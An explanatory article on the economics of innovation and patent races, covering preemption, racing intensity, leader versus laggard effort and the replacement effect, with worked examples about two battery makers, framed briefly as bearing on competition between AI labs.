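# Innovation-Race Economics and the Escape-Competition Effect as Predictors of AI Racing

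## What is an innovation race?

An innovation race is a competition in which firms invest in research and earn more by being first, or ahead, than by being second. The standard example is a patent race, in which several firms seek the same invention, one patents it, and the others get little return on their spending. Economists have modeled such races mathematically since the 1970s. They have found that a clear lead can make rivals give up, and that firms invest the most when they are level with each other. Both findings are relevant to AI labs, the companies that train frontier AI models, because one lab can suddenly catch up with another or pull away. The findings come from different kinds of model, and each holds only under certain assumptions about what the firms are racing for, how they pay for research, and whether their past research still helps them.

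### Two firms and a prize

Two imaginary battery makers, Alder and Birch, both want to invent a cell that charges in one minute. The winner's prize is all the later profits from the cell, valued at the moment of discovery. The loser may get nothing, but *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) also allows for a smaller prize when a patent does not fully keep imitators out.

Effort is what a firm spends per unit of time to advance. Spending more raises the chance of a discovery but does not determine when it will happen. Economists express that chance as a hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that the discovery happens now, if it has not happened yet. With a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, Alder has about a one per cent chance of finding the cell in any given week if it has not been found before then. Over a full year the chance is 39 per cent, and the average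 wait is two years.

If Alder's technology is better than Birch's, Alder is the leader, Birch is the laggard, and the technological distance between them is the gap.

So far this is a single-prize race, which ends when one firm reaches the goal and takes most or all of the reward. A lead in such a race earns nothing by itself and is valuable only because it improves the odds of winning. Now suppose that Alder and Birch already sell batteries, and that each improvement moves a firm one rung up a ladder with no top. This is a step-by-step race, in which each firm's earnings this month depend on the gap between the firms this month. *Two Ways to the Top* contains a model of this type, with two firms on a ladder of product quality. In the model, the gap fully describes the state of the contest, and a wider gap brings the leader a larger flow of profit. The leader therefore earns more for as long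 as it stays ahead, and its profit falls as soon as it loses the lead.

### A change of gap and a change of competition

People who say "competition drives innovation" may be making either of two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

One claim is about whether two firms spend more or less on innovation when the gap between them closes. An example is a market where Birch was two rungs behind Alder and has just drawn level, while the customers and everything else about the market have stayed the same.

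The other claim is about how fiercely the firms compete at a given gap. Competition can become fiercer without any change in Birch's position. Buyers may become more willing to switch brands, so that two level firms can no longer both charge comfortably profitable prices, or a third battery maker may join the search. The escape-competition effect, in which fiercer competition gives level firms more to gain from getting ahead, is about this intensity of competition, whereas the idea that a long lead makes a rival quit is about the gap.

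When a lagging competitor suddenly catches up, the gap between rivals changes. The earliest models of innovation races don't directly describe the effects of this change, because they can vary only the number of rivals or the intensity of their price competition.

### The first models: a running cost

The foundational models are all single-prize races. Each firm chooses its effort once, at the start, and that effort fixes its hazard rate throughout the race. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) had firms pay for research in a lump sum at the outset. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) published a closely related model. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply with the same main title, kept almost all of Loury's model but added a running cost that firms pay until one of them makes the discovery. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, put all of these models into one notation,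 which makes it possible to work an example by hand.

Let x be Alder's hazard rate, a Birch's hazard rate, V the prize, and r the discount rate. Spending more always raises Alder's hazard rate, so x also measures effort. Research at rate x costs x²/2 per year, so each equal increase in x costs more than the last.

While the race is on, Alder's expected winnings accrue at rate xV and its research bill at rate x²/2. The race ends at rate x + a, since either firm can end it, and later money counts for less at rate r. Adding up the discounted flows gives the value of Alder's place in the race:

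W = (xV − x²/2) / (r + x + a)

Alder chooses x to make W as large as possible. Raising x slightly increases the top of the fraction at a rate of V − x and the bottom at a rate of one, so the fraction stops growing when V − x equals W. Alder's best choice is therefore x = V − W, the prize minus the value of still being in the race. This difference is what Alder would gain by making the discovery now. Vickers derives the same rule for other cost functions, showing that a firm raises effort until the next unit costs as much as that gain.

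Solving for x gives

x = √((r + a)² + 2V(r + a)) − (r + a)

Suppose V is 2, which can stand for $2 billion, and r is 0.1 a year. If Alder is alone, a is zero, x is about 0.54, and Alder's place in the race is worth 1.46. Nobody else can take the cell, so finding it today instead of later gains Alder only 0.54, and Alder does not hurry. It spends about $146 million a year and waits 22 months on average to find the cell.

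If Birch joined the race and also worked at 0.54, Alder's best reply would be 1.08. Birch's best reply to 1.08 is 1.29, and the replies converge at about 1.36 for each firm. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm wants to change its choice given the other's. Each firm now spends about $930 million a year, more than six times what the lone firm spent, and the average wait for the cell drops below five months. Spending rises because W falls. With a rival, a place in the unfinished race is worth only 0.64, so each firm has much more to gain by ending the race at once.

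Racing leaves the two firms worse off. If one owner controlled both research programmes and cared only about the $2 billion, it would run each at 0.40, and together they would be worth $1.6 billion instead of $1.27 billion. Loury had also found that, with a fixed number of firms, each invests more than is best for all, because it ignores how its own speed reduces the others' chances. This result still holds under Lee and Wilde's different form of cost. However, it leaves out the public's gains from having the invention early, which may well exceed the winner's profits.

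### Why the form of cost matters

Suppose that Alder has to pay the x²/2 once, on the first day, and never again. Its expected profit becomes xV/(r + x + a) − x²/2. With the same prize and discount rate, the equilibrium hazard rates are these:

| Firms in the race | Each firm's hazard rate, one-off outlay | Each firm's hazard rate, running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.36 |
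| 3 | 0.66 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.72 |

Additional rivals make each firm work harder when research is a running cost, but less hard when it is a one-off outlay. Loury listed the second result among his main conclusions. It holds from two firms upwards, but the first rival can have the opposite effect, as the table shows. This is because, under Loury's conditions, a faster rival raises a firm's outlay as long as the firm's own hazard rate is greater than the rivals' combined rate plus the discount rate. A lone firm's rate of 0.52 is well above the threshold of 0.1, so the first rival raises its outlay. With two or more equal firms, no firm's rate can exceed its rivals' combined rate, so each new rival lowers the others' outlays.

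The effect reverses because a rival changes how much Alder spends only when the cost is a running one. If Alder pays the full cost on the first day, that money is gone whoever wins, so another competitor only lowers the chance of earning a return on it. If Alder pays as it goes, a rival that finishes early also ends Alder's spending, so Alder is just as likely to lose but has less money at risk.

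Vickers warns against reading too much into the contrast, since it compares a lump sum with a rate of spending. A firm that spends faster can still spend less in total if the race ends sooner. In the example, when a third firm joins under a running cost, each firm's yearly spending rises, but its expected total spending falls from about $340 million to about $270 million. Discovery comes sooner with more firms under both forms of cost.

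Vickers found it hard to choose between the two forms, and real research plainly has some of each. He sketched a combined version in which laboratories and equipment are a sunk cost and researchers are paid until the race ends. In that version, more rivals may raise or lower effort, and the theory alone is not enough to tell which. So even in the simplest models, whether the popular belief that more competitors mean a more frantic race holds depends on how much of its spending a firm can still stop.

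These models also assume that each firm's chance of discovery is independent of the other's. If Alder and Birch each have a hazard rate of 1.36, the combined rate at which someone finds the cell is 2.73. This is reasonable if they try different chemistries but doubtful if both follow the same recipe, since the second firm would then mostly repeat the first firm's work. Vickers let the degree of overlap vary and found that when firms are free to enter, more overlap leaves fewer of them in the race, with each doing more research. A small edge in effort then has a larger effect on who wins. Müller and Upmann, in *Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races*, also drop the assumption that the rate of discovery grows in proportion to the number of active firms. In their model, the returns to joint research determine whether the firms try to shut each other out or coordinate.

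### Nobody is ever ahead

A more obvious complaint is that Alder and Birch choose their spending once and can't change it. Reinganum argued in 1982 that a sensible model must let firms adjust their spending during the race, because a rival can finish first at any moment. In her model, a firm can base its effort on the date and on how much knowledge it and its rivals have built up.

In equilibrium, the firms' effort depends only on the date, not on knowledge, and it rises over time. According to Vickers, it rises because Reinganum discounted the costs of research but not the prize, and because she gave the race a fixed last day. When he discounted both and let the race run indefinitely, effort became constant and exactly matched the corresponding case of Lee and Wilde's model. In the example, Alder and Birch could change their effort every morning but would always choose 1.36.

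This happens because all these models use an exponential distribution for the time to discovery, in which the probability that z units of knowledge are not enough for the invention is e^(−z). If Alder has already built up u units without success, the probability that another z units will also fail is e^(−(u+z)) divided by e^(−u), which is still e^(−z) because u cancels out. A firm that has worked for ten years is therefore exactly as close to the discovery as a firm that started yesterday and spends at the same rate, just as someone who has thrown a die forty times without a six is no nearer to throwing one. Doraszelski calls these memoryless models for this reason.

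These models make the convenient assumption that past effort does not affect a firm's chance of making the discovery. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that no firm can then pull ahead, so a lead cannot drive rivals out and all the firms compete until the discovery. Vickers, who used the same models for other purposes, agreed that they are not properly models of races, because past effort matters in a race.

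Doraszelski writes a firm's hazard rate as λu + γz^ψ, where u now stands for the firm's current effort and z for its stock of knowledge from past work. λ and γ measure how much each contributes, and ψ determines how the value of knowledge grows with the stock. In the memoryless models, γ is zero, so past work has no effect on the hazard rate. When γ is positive, accumulated knowledge raises the hazard rate, so a firm can be ahead and its rival has a reason to care about that lead. A model can also make past work count by dividing the research into stages that a firm has to complete in order.

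Without some such change, the question about the gap cannot arise, because the memoryless models contain no gap. They describe how firms respond to the number of their rivals and to how fast those rivals work. If Birch doubled its research staff and Alder could choose again, Alder would have a reason to respond, because a would be higher. If Birch instead announced that years of work had brought its cell close to a working prototype, Alder's best choice would still be 1.36.

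## When does one firm preempt another?

Once past work counts towards a discovery, Alder might give up when Birch announces a near-finished prototype. Economists call it preemption when a firm's early move or lead makes it unprofitable for a rival to compete. Early theories disagreed sharply about how large the lead has to be. In models without randomness, such as those of Gilbert and Newbery, the slightest advantage was enough to keep rivals from competing, while in the memoryless models no firm ever quit.

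Fudenberg and colleagues used three small models to study cases between these extremes. In these models, whether one firm preempts another depends on whether the laggard can leapfrog the leader, becoming the new favourite instead of just drawing level. A laggard that can never become the favourite should quit, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

### Why a week's lead can be enough

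In the first of these models, a firm's hazard rate depends only on its experience, which is the total time it has spent on the research. Every active firm pays the same amount per year, and none can speed up. Two firms that stay in the race therefore gain experience at the same pace, and the one that started first keeps its lead until somebody makes the discovery. A firm that stops can't come back. Research is profitable for a firm on its own, but two firms that stay in until the end lose money on average.

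A simplified case shows why the laggard quits. Alder and Birch each need a year of preparation before they can find the cell. After that, each firm's hazard rate is 1 a year. Research costs $1 billion a year throughout, the prize is $2.4 billion, and interest is small enough to ignore. A lone firm expects a profit of $400 million. If both firms start together and neither quits, each expects to lose $300 million.

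Now suppose Alder starts one week before Birch. We can reason backwards from a later date, when Alder has about eight and a half months of preparation left. At that point Alder expects to break even with Birch still in the race, so from then on it has no reason to quit. Birch, a week behind, would lose about $46 million on average by continuing from that point, so it quits then if it hasn't already.

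Alder can work this out at the start. Holding on until Birch quits costs Alder about $270 million at most, and a race without a rival will then be worth about $690 million, so Alder holds on. Birch can work out that Alder will hold on and that staying in for a few months would only add to its own losses, so it never starts. Birch would have won 49 per cent of the time if both firms had stayed in.

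Fudenberg and colleagues prove the result for any hazard rate that rises continuously with experience, and for any head start, however short. They call it ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

The proof assumes that a firm plans only what it would still want to do when the time came. If Birch, the laggard, could commit to staying in whatever happened, the best reply for Alder, the leader, would be to quit. Preemption also depends on the size of the prize. With a prize of $4 billion, two firms that started together would each expect a profit of $500 million even if neither quit, and a week's lead would drive nobody out. A small lead drives out the rival only when the race can't support two firms and the laggard can't overtake the leader.

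### Research in stages

The laggard's position improves if the research has an intermediate goal that the laggard might reach first. In the second model, firms have to make a preliminary discovery before they can work on the final one, and everyone learns immediately when a firm has made the preliminary discovery. For the battery makers, the preliminary discovery might be a suitable chemistry, and the final one might be a cell that a factory can produce.

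Assume that each stage has a constant hazard rate of 1 a year, with the same running cost and the same $2.4 billion prize. If Alder finds the chemistry first, Birch quits, because it would lose $150 million on average by continuing. Alder's position is then worth $1.4 billion. Before either firm finds the chemistry, each has an even chance of gaining that position. The search costs each firm $500 million on average, so being in the race is worth $200 million to each. Both firms therefore compete, although both would lose money on average if neither ever quit.

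A week's head start has no effect in this version, because experience doesn't raise the chance of finding the chemistry. Fudenberg and colleagues also consider a first stage in which experience does raise that chance, so the firm with the head start is the favourite from the beginning. The laggard may still find the chemistry first and take the lead. Depending on the costs and the prize, the laggard may quit at once, compete until a certain date and then quit, or stay for good unless the leader finishes the first stage early.

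The date of the preliminary discovery matters because a firm with enough first-stage experience expects to finish the stage soon too, so it no longer quits when its rival finishes first. The discovery therefore drives the rival out only if it comes early. The laggard's possible reward shrinks as the search goes on, so it may compete for a while and then give up.

Dividing a race into stages doesn't guarantee competition. Fudenberg and colleagues note that if firms can work intensely enough in the first stage to use up the full value of winning it, a small head start may again drive the laggard out at the beginning. The amount of luck also matters. *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning* (Lippman and McCardle, 1987) studies two firms whose learning is random. If the firms are identical, the leader never drops out, and the follower drops out only if the leader gains a significant lead.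 If one firm values the invention more or does research more efficiently, even the leader may find it best to quit.

### Seeing a rival's progress late

A firm can leapfrog a rival even without luck if the rival learns too late what the firm has been doing. The observation lag is the time between a firm's advance and its rivals learning of it. Fudenberg and colleagues isolate the effect of this lag in their third model by removing chance from the research itself.

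Two firms are each a known number of steps from the invention. In each period a firm can stand still at no cost, take one step at a low cost, or take two steps at a high cost. The double step costs more than two single steps, so a firm without a rival always takes one step at a time. Each firm knows where its rival stood at the end of the last period, but has to choose its own move before seeing the rival's. The first firm to reach the invention gets the prize. If both arrive in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles an exact tie.

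When the finish is close enough, the firms behave as follows:

| Gap between the firms | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both firms take the double step | Both firms take the double step |
| One step | Randomises between one step and two | Randomises between quitting and two steps |
| Two steps or more | Takes one step | Quits |

A laggard that is two steps behind can at best finish the period one step behind, because the leader keeps moving. That position is worth nothing on average, so any spending would be wasted. The laggard quits, and the leader slows to the pace of a monopolist. This slowdown also appears in other races. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player. In that model, the rival makes a difference only in the first stage, if at all.

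In one example, the prize is 100, a single step costs 5 and a double step costs 12. Two level firms eight steps from the end will each spend 48 on four double steps for an even chance of the prize, so each expects to gain only 2. A lone firm would spend 40 on eight single steps and gain 60. If level firms are further than eight steps from the end, racing all the way would cost more than an even chance of winning is worth, so they randomise among all three choices and expect to gain nothing. One firm then soon falls behind and quits.

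A gap of one step is harder to analyse because each firm does worse if it is predictable. If the leader were sure to go slowly, the laggard would run and draw level. If the leader were sure to run, the laggard would quit, and the leader would regret spending money on speed. In equilibrium, each firm chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

Take a leader that is 3 steps from the end and a laggard that is 4 steps from it, and let p be the probability that the leader goes slowly. Quitting gives the laggard zero. Running costs 12 and leaves the laggard with 2 steps to go. If the leader has gone slowly, it also has 2 steps to go. Each firm will then pay 12 for an even chance of 100, so being level is worth 50 − 12 = 38. If the leader has run, the laggard is still a step behind and has nothing to hope for. The laggard is indifferent when

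38p − 12 = 0, which gives p = 12/38 ≈ 0.32.

The leader's choice depends on what the laggard does. Its expected gains are these:

| | Laggard quits | Laggard runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leader goes slowly | 100 − 15 = 85 | 38 − 5 = 33 |
| Leader runs | 100 − 12 − 5 = 83 | 88 − 12 = 76 |

The 88 is the value of being one step from the end with the laggard two steps from it, since the leader can then make sure of the prize by paying for one more double step. If q is the probability that the laggard quits, the leader is indifferent when

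85q + 33(1 − q) = 83q + 76(1 − q), which gives q = 43/45 ≈ 0.96.

Running lowers the leader's payoff by only 2 if the laggard has quit, but raises it by 43 if the laggard is chasing. A 4 per cent chance of a chase is therefore enough to keep the leader running about two thirds of the time. The laggard draws level in only about 1.4 per cent of cases. The one-step lead therefore nearly always drives the laggard out at once, yet the leader usually moves faster than it would if it had never had a rival.

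The leader is more likely to go slowly when the end of the race is further away, because catching up is then worth less to the laggard. With a one-step lead, the leader goes slowly with probability 0.46 when it has 5 steps left and 0.86 when it has 7.

Doubling the prize to 200 has the opposite effect on the leader. At 3 steps and 4 steps, the leader goes slowly with probability only 0.14. Fudenberg and colleagues write that a larger reward also raises the laggard's expected effort. Under their own indifference condition, however, the laggard here quits with probability 0.98, so it runs less often than before. A larger prize does lengthen the part of the course where a laggard one step behind sometimes runs, but it changes nothing when the gap is two steps or more.

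With the same numbers, the model predicts that spending rises sharply when a laggard suddenly catches up. Suppose that a stroke of luck from outside the model moves a laggard from two steps behind to level with the leader, close to the finish. Before the change, the leader spends 5 a period and the laggard spends nothing. Afterward, each firm spends 12, so their combined spending rises from 5 to 24, although the prize and the cost of research have not changed.

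The lead a firm needs to preempt its rival depends on how often the firms see each other's progress. When Fudenberg and colleagues halve the length of the period, along with the size and cost of each move, the lead that makes a laggard quit for certain also halves. For example, if a slow firm advances one step a year and progress becomes visible once a year, the laggard quits when it is two years of slow work behind. If progress becomes visible every six months, it quits when it is one year behind. As the delay in seeing progress shrinks to zero, the race returns to ε-preemption. A laggard therefore stays in the race partly because the leader can't see it catching up. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) likewise found that such games last longer when firms hold private information.

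In this model the laggard's expected gain is zero at every gap. Fudenberg and colleagues don't claim that this always holds, because a laggard could expect a profit if discovery were uncertain enough and the observation lag long enough.

### The rush to launch first

Preemption can also change a launch date when no research remains to be done. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied firms that choose when to adopt an available technology. They found that, with two firms, the threat of preemption makes adopting first and adopting second equally profitable.

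Suppose Alder and Birch both know how to make the fast-charging cell, so each needs only a factory. A factory costs $1 billion today, and the cost falls at a rate of 20 per cent a year. A sole seller of the cell earns $100 million a year, two sellers earn $40 million each, and the discount rate is 10 per cent.

If Alder were guaranteed to go first, it would wait five and a half years for the factory to become cheaper. Birch would follow after about ten years. In today's money, Alder's plan would be worth $166 million and Birch's $97 million.

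Without the guarantee, Birch would rather build just before Alder than wait to be second. Alder would then rather build just before Birch, and so on. This threat of preemption moves the first launch earlier until being first is worth no more than being second, which happens at about 2.7 years. That is almost three years before the date Alder would have chosen with its guarantee, and the first factory costs $587 million instead of $333 million. Each firm is then worth $97 million. The second launch still comes after ten years, because the second firm has nobody left to preempt.

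Fudenberg and Tirole found two limits to this result. With more than two firms, those that adopt at different places in the order need not earn equal profits. And if the gain from moving first is small enough, all the firms can wait and adopt together at the late date that is best for them jointly. By contrast, firms in Reinganum's earlier analysis commit to dates in advance and must end up adopting at different times. A forecast that rivals will rush therefore requires evidence that the first to launch gains a lot before the others follow.

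### Waiting for fear of starting a race

In the factory example, everyone knows what the cell will earn. A firm that is unsure of this has another reason to wait, because it may learn that the investment is a bad one. Economists treat the chance to invest later as an option, like the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and the firm gives up that option when it invests.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, working paper 2000, journal article 2002) puts this option into a patent race. Each of two firms decides when to start a research programme. Starting costs a fixed sum K, which the firm can't recover, and gives it a constant hazard rate h of making the discovery. The patent's value changes randomly over time, and the first firm to make the discovery receives all of it.

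A firm's best plan is to start when the patent's value first reaches a trigger. If the patent's value has no upward or downward trend, the trigger for a firm without a rival is

β/(β − 1) × (r + h)/h × K, where β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

Here r is the discount rate and σ is the volatility, which measures how widely the patent's value swings over a year. The terms after the first multiplication sign give the patent value at which the programme breaks even. The fraction β/(β − 1) is the markup for waiting, and it grows with volatility.

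With K at $100 million, h at 0.1 a year and r at 10 per cent, a lone firm breaks even at a patent value of $200 million. If volatility is 30 per cent, the markup is 1.93, and the firm waits until the patent is worth $387 million. A rival can make the first start come either earlier or later than that, as these triggers show:

| | Volatility of 30 per cent | Volatility of 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
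| Lone firm starts | $387 million | $703 million |
| First of two rivals starts | $248 million | $1,055 million |
| Second of two rivals starts | $480 million | $1,055 million |

At the lower volatility, the firms behave much like those in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Each fears that the other will start first, so one of them starts when the patent is worth little more than the break-even value. At the higher volatility, both firms wait even longer than a lone firm would, and then start together.

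The reason is that starting research also prompts the rival to start sooner. Once Alder's programme is running, Alder might take the patent on any day, so Birch's option to wait is worth less. Alder's lead would therefore be brief, and if Alder foresees this, it may prefer not to begin. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until someone tries to break away. When the firms finally start, they start at the same time.

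Weeds calculates that joint waiting is more likely when the patent's value is more volatile, when the discount rate is higher, and when each programme is slower to succeed. If a programme is likely to succeed almost immediately after it starts, a firm that waits will probably lose the patent to its rival, so the first firm starts as soon as it can expect to break even.

Joint waiting is fragile, however, because wherever it is possible, an early start by one firm is also an equilibrium. Weeds expects the firms to wait because both are better off that way, but each has to trust that the other expects the same. If Alder believes that Birch is about to start, Alder's best response is to start first. Joint waiting isn't ideal for the firms either. A common owner of both programmes would start one earlier than waiting rivals do but later than rushing rivals do, and would hold the other back for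 longer still.

In Weeds's model, the leader also has only a temporary advantage. If Alder has not made the discovery by the time Birch starts, the two are equally likely to win from then on. Weeds notes that if a programme's hazard rate grew with experience, the leader would keep its advantage, and the incentive to preempt would be stronger.

Later models make a launch date even harder to forecast. In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023), the second firm can enter a market more cheaply than the first, so each firm has a reason to let the other go first, and entry comes significantly later. In *Networks, options and preemptions*, which covers technologies with network effects, the possibility of preemption may delay the first adoption by making simultaneous adoption more likely, and greater uncertainty may even bring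 the first adoption forward.

Launch dates alone aren't enough to establish that firms are rushing to preempt each other, because competition also affects timing by reducing what each firm earns after it adopts. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* separates the two effects for American hospitals that bought magnetic resonance imaging scanners. It uses differences between local markets to estimate the hospitals' profits and costs, then calculates when they would have bought scanners under other conditions. Competition changed the dates substantially, mostly because hospitals took business from each other and less because of preemption.

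## Does the leader or the laggard work harder?

If the laggard stays in the race, both firms must decide how hard to work. Fudenberg and colleagues allowed each firm at most three speeds, which is too few to answer this question. In later models, a firm can choose any level of effort and change it whenever either firm makes progress. In most of them, the leader works harder than the laggard, and both work hardest when they are level near the end. The laggard may work harder than the leader if the leader's past research keeps improving its chances without further spending, or if the leader already sells a product that the invention would replace.

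### A race in two stages

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) splits the research in Lee and Wilde's running-cost model into two equally difficult stages, like the chemistry and the finished cell in the earlier two-stage example. Past work on a stage doesn't improve a firm's chance of finishing it, so a firm is ahead only when it has finished a stage that its rival hasn't. Both firms can then choose a new level of effort.

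Vickers solved a version with no discounting and the same research cost as in the first battery example, x²/2 a year. With a prize of $2 billion, his solution implies the following:

| Position in the race | Value of the firm's place | Value after its own next success | Effort (hazard rate) | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, two stages left | $524 million | $1,241 million | 0.72 | $257 million |
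| Leader, one stage left | $1,241 million | $2,000 million | 0.76 | $288 million |
| Laggard, two stages left | $165 million | $667 million | 0.50 | $126 million |
| Level, one stage left | $667 million | $2,000 million | 1.33 | $889 million |

As before, a firm raises its effort until the next unit of effort costs as much as a success would gain. If Alder is ahead, its next success wins the prize, which adds about $760 million to the value of its place. Birch's next success would only bring it level with Alder, which adds about $500 million. So Alder works harder and wins the race about 80 per cent of the time.

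If Birch draws level, both firms have more to gain. The value of Alder's position falls from $1,241 million to $667 million, so winning would now add $1,333 million. Birch is now also one success away from the prize and has the same amount to gain. Their combined spending rises from $414 million a year to almost $1.8 billion, partly because each firm speeds up in response to the other, as in the one-stage race.

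Grossman and Shapiro prove that these rankings hold for any cost function in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The leader outspends the laggard, and both work harder if the laggard catches up. Firms that are level also work harder in the second stage than in the first.

There is no such general result for the moment when one firm first pulls ahead. The new leader is closer to the prize, which encourages it to speed up. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, Alder would work at 0.45 in the first stage and 0.54 in the second, even without a rival. But the laggard may slow down or quit, which gives the leader less reason to hurry. In most of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations where the laggard stayed in the race, the leader sped up. The laggard never sped up in these simulations, although they constructed a separate example in which the laggard would.

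A leader may not want to share what it knows, even for a fee, because a level race is so expensive. Suppose Alder licensed its first-stage result to Birch. Birch would save the cost of the first stage, but the combined value of the two firms' positions would fall from $1,407 million to $1,333 million, so no fee could leave both better off. Grossman and Shapiro found that licensing is more attractive when the firms discount the future heavily or when the cost of extra effort rises steeply. A high discount rate makes a second laboratory more useful, and steep costs keep the level race from becoming so intense.

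### A tug-of-war

Harris and Vickers studied longer races in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their main model, which describes the state of the race with a single number, the leader works harder than the laggard, and effort rises as the gap closes. In a second model, which needs two numbers, the same results hold only under certain conditions.

Vickers's thesis contains a simple race of the one-number kind, which he calls a tug-of-war. The prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead, so only the gap matters. With a $2 billion prize for getting three stages ahead, his formulas give these results, with values rounded to the nearest $10 million:

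| Gap | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Value of leader's place | Value of laggard's place | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.64 | $410 million | $410 million | $820 million |
| One stage | 0.64 | 0.32 | $1,040 million | $90 million | $1,130 million |
| Two stages | 0.32 | 0.08 | $1,680 million | $10 million | $1,690 million |

The leader works twice as hard as the laggard when it is one stage ahead and four times as hard when it is two stages ahead. A leader that is one stage ahead works exactly as hard as a firm that is level with its rival, and it slows down only once it is two stages ahead.

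In a three-stage race that Vickers worked out, a leader's effort falls as it pulls further ahead, even though it is also getting closer to the finish. A leader with two stages left against its rival's three works at 0.62. Once it has only one left, its effort drops to 0.34. Here the leader's effort depends more on how close the rival is than on how close the prize is. In a laboratory experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* found the ranking that these models suggest, with tied players making the most effort, leaders less and followers the least.

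The last column of the tug-of-war table helps to explain why the leader works harder. Suppose Alder is one stage ahead. Its place will be worth $1,680 million if it makes the next advance and $410 million if Birch does, so it has $1,270 million at stake. Birch has only $400 million at stake, since its place will be worth $410 million if it advances and $10 million if Alder does. Alder has more at stake because the two firms spend less on fighting each other when they are far apart, which makes them worth more together.

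Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found this tendency in a more general model of two competing firms. The gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' joint payoffs, though this is one of several effects in the model and doesn't determine the direction alone. The effect narrows the gap if two level firms together earn more than a leader and a laggard do.

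How the firms compete for customers can therefore determine who gets ahead. In another of Vickers's models, two firms bid for a series of patents, each for a better technology than the last, and sell their products between auctions. If they compete fiercely on price, the firm with the lower costs wins every auction and becomes increasingly dominant. If competition is milder and each invention isn't too revolutionary, the firm with the higher costs can win the next patent and take the lead.

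### When old research keeps working

In a race with stages, finishing one stage lets a firm start the next stage but doesn't help the firm finish it, so a leader that stops spending has no chance of winning. Doraszelski instead assumes that accumulated knowledge helps. Under his hazard rate, λu + γz^ψ, a firm with a large stock of knowledge, z, may make the discovery even if its current effort, u, is zero.

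One of Doraszelski's examples is a laboratory that grows bacterial cultures. Each culture takes time to produce a result, so a laboratory that started many last month may succeed this month without starting any more. The leader can then save money at little risk, while the laggard has to build up the stock the leader already has. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect.

When ψ is 1, so that each unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the hazard rate, the laggard outspends the leader. Doraszelski had to solve the model numerically, and across hundreds of parameter combinations he found only a few exceptions, which he attributed to computational errors. For a given total of knowledge, combined spending was highest when the firms' stocks were unequal and lowest when they were equal, the reverse of the tug-of-war pattern.

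The laggard's greater effort doesn't make it the favourite. In one example, the laggard starts with no knowledge and the leader with one and a half times the stock that both firms would eventually settle at. The laggard spends more than the leader throughout and steadily narrows the gap, but it wins only about 28 per cent of the time. The leader can ease off because it is still likely to win.

The result weakens when ψ is 2, which makes each extra unit of knowledge worth more than the last. A laggard with little knowledge then spends less than the leader and tries to catch up only after it has built up more knowledge. Competition was fiercest between equals in 74 per cent of the cases Doraszelski computed with this value. He also expected the balance of effort to shift towards the leader if knowledge were useful only in combination with current effort, because the leader could no longer rely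 on its past work alone.

Doraszelski's model also gives Alder a reason to respond when Birch announces a near-finished prototype. If Alder has a large stock of knowledge itself, it spends more, because the race will probably be over soon and it can afford a high rate of spending for a short time. If Alder knows little, it cuts back. In one set of examples, making the prize ten times smaller led firms to always cut back when a rival learned more, and making it ten times larger led them to always spend more.

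The rule that level firms work hardest can also fail under a different assumption about the finish. In *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, Hörner (2004) removed the finish, so two firms keep innovating and the gap between them keeps changing. Firms in his model invest in two situations: when they are far enough ahead, to make their lead durable, and when they are behind, to regain the lead and keep their rival from getting out of reach.

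*Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2019) assumes that innovation becomes more expensive for a follower as it falls further behind, which gives the leader another reason to extend its lead. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) notes that, for races without a finish, small changes in a model's parameters can determine whether it predicts lasting competition or an entrenched leader.

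### A leader that already earns profits

In the single-prize examples so far, neither firm earned anything until the race was over. Now suppose that Alder already earns $100 million a year selling an older battery, while Birch sells nothing. A sole seller of the fast-charging cell would earn $200 million a year.

Economists call the cell a drastic innovation if it is so much better that nobody will buy the old battery. Birch would then gain $200 million a year by inventing it, but Alder would gain only $100 million because it would lose the income from its old battery. This replacement effect, which Arrow pointed out in 1962, gives an established firm less reason to innovate than an outsider has.

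Gilbert and Newbery (1982) considered what the established firm loses if another firm innovates. Suppose the cell isn't drastic, and that if Birch patents it, Birch will earn $120 million a year and Alder will still earn $50 million. If the patent is auctioned, Birch will bid up to $120 million a year and Alder up to $150 million, the difference between its profit as the only seller and its profit when competing with Birch. Alder wins because a single seller earns more than two competing sellers combined. Economists call this the efficiency effect. The tendency that Budd and colleagues found works the same way, since joint profits are higher if the leader stays ahead.

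An auction has a winner straight away, but in actual research both firms may fail for years, and Alder keeps its $100 million a year until one succeeds. Reinganum (1983) therefore replaced the auction with a race in which the date of discovery is random. According to Parra's (2019) summary in *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, Reinganum found that the efficiency effect can outweigh the replacement effect only if the innovation isn't drastic.

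The running-cost model from the first battery example, with a discount rate of 10 per cent, shows both outcomes:

| Type of innovation | Alder's hazard rate | Birch's hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Not drastic | 0.96 | 0.86 |

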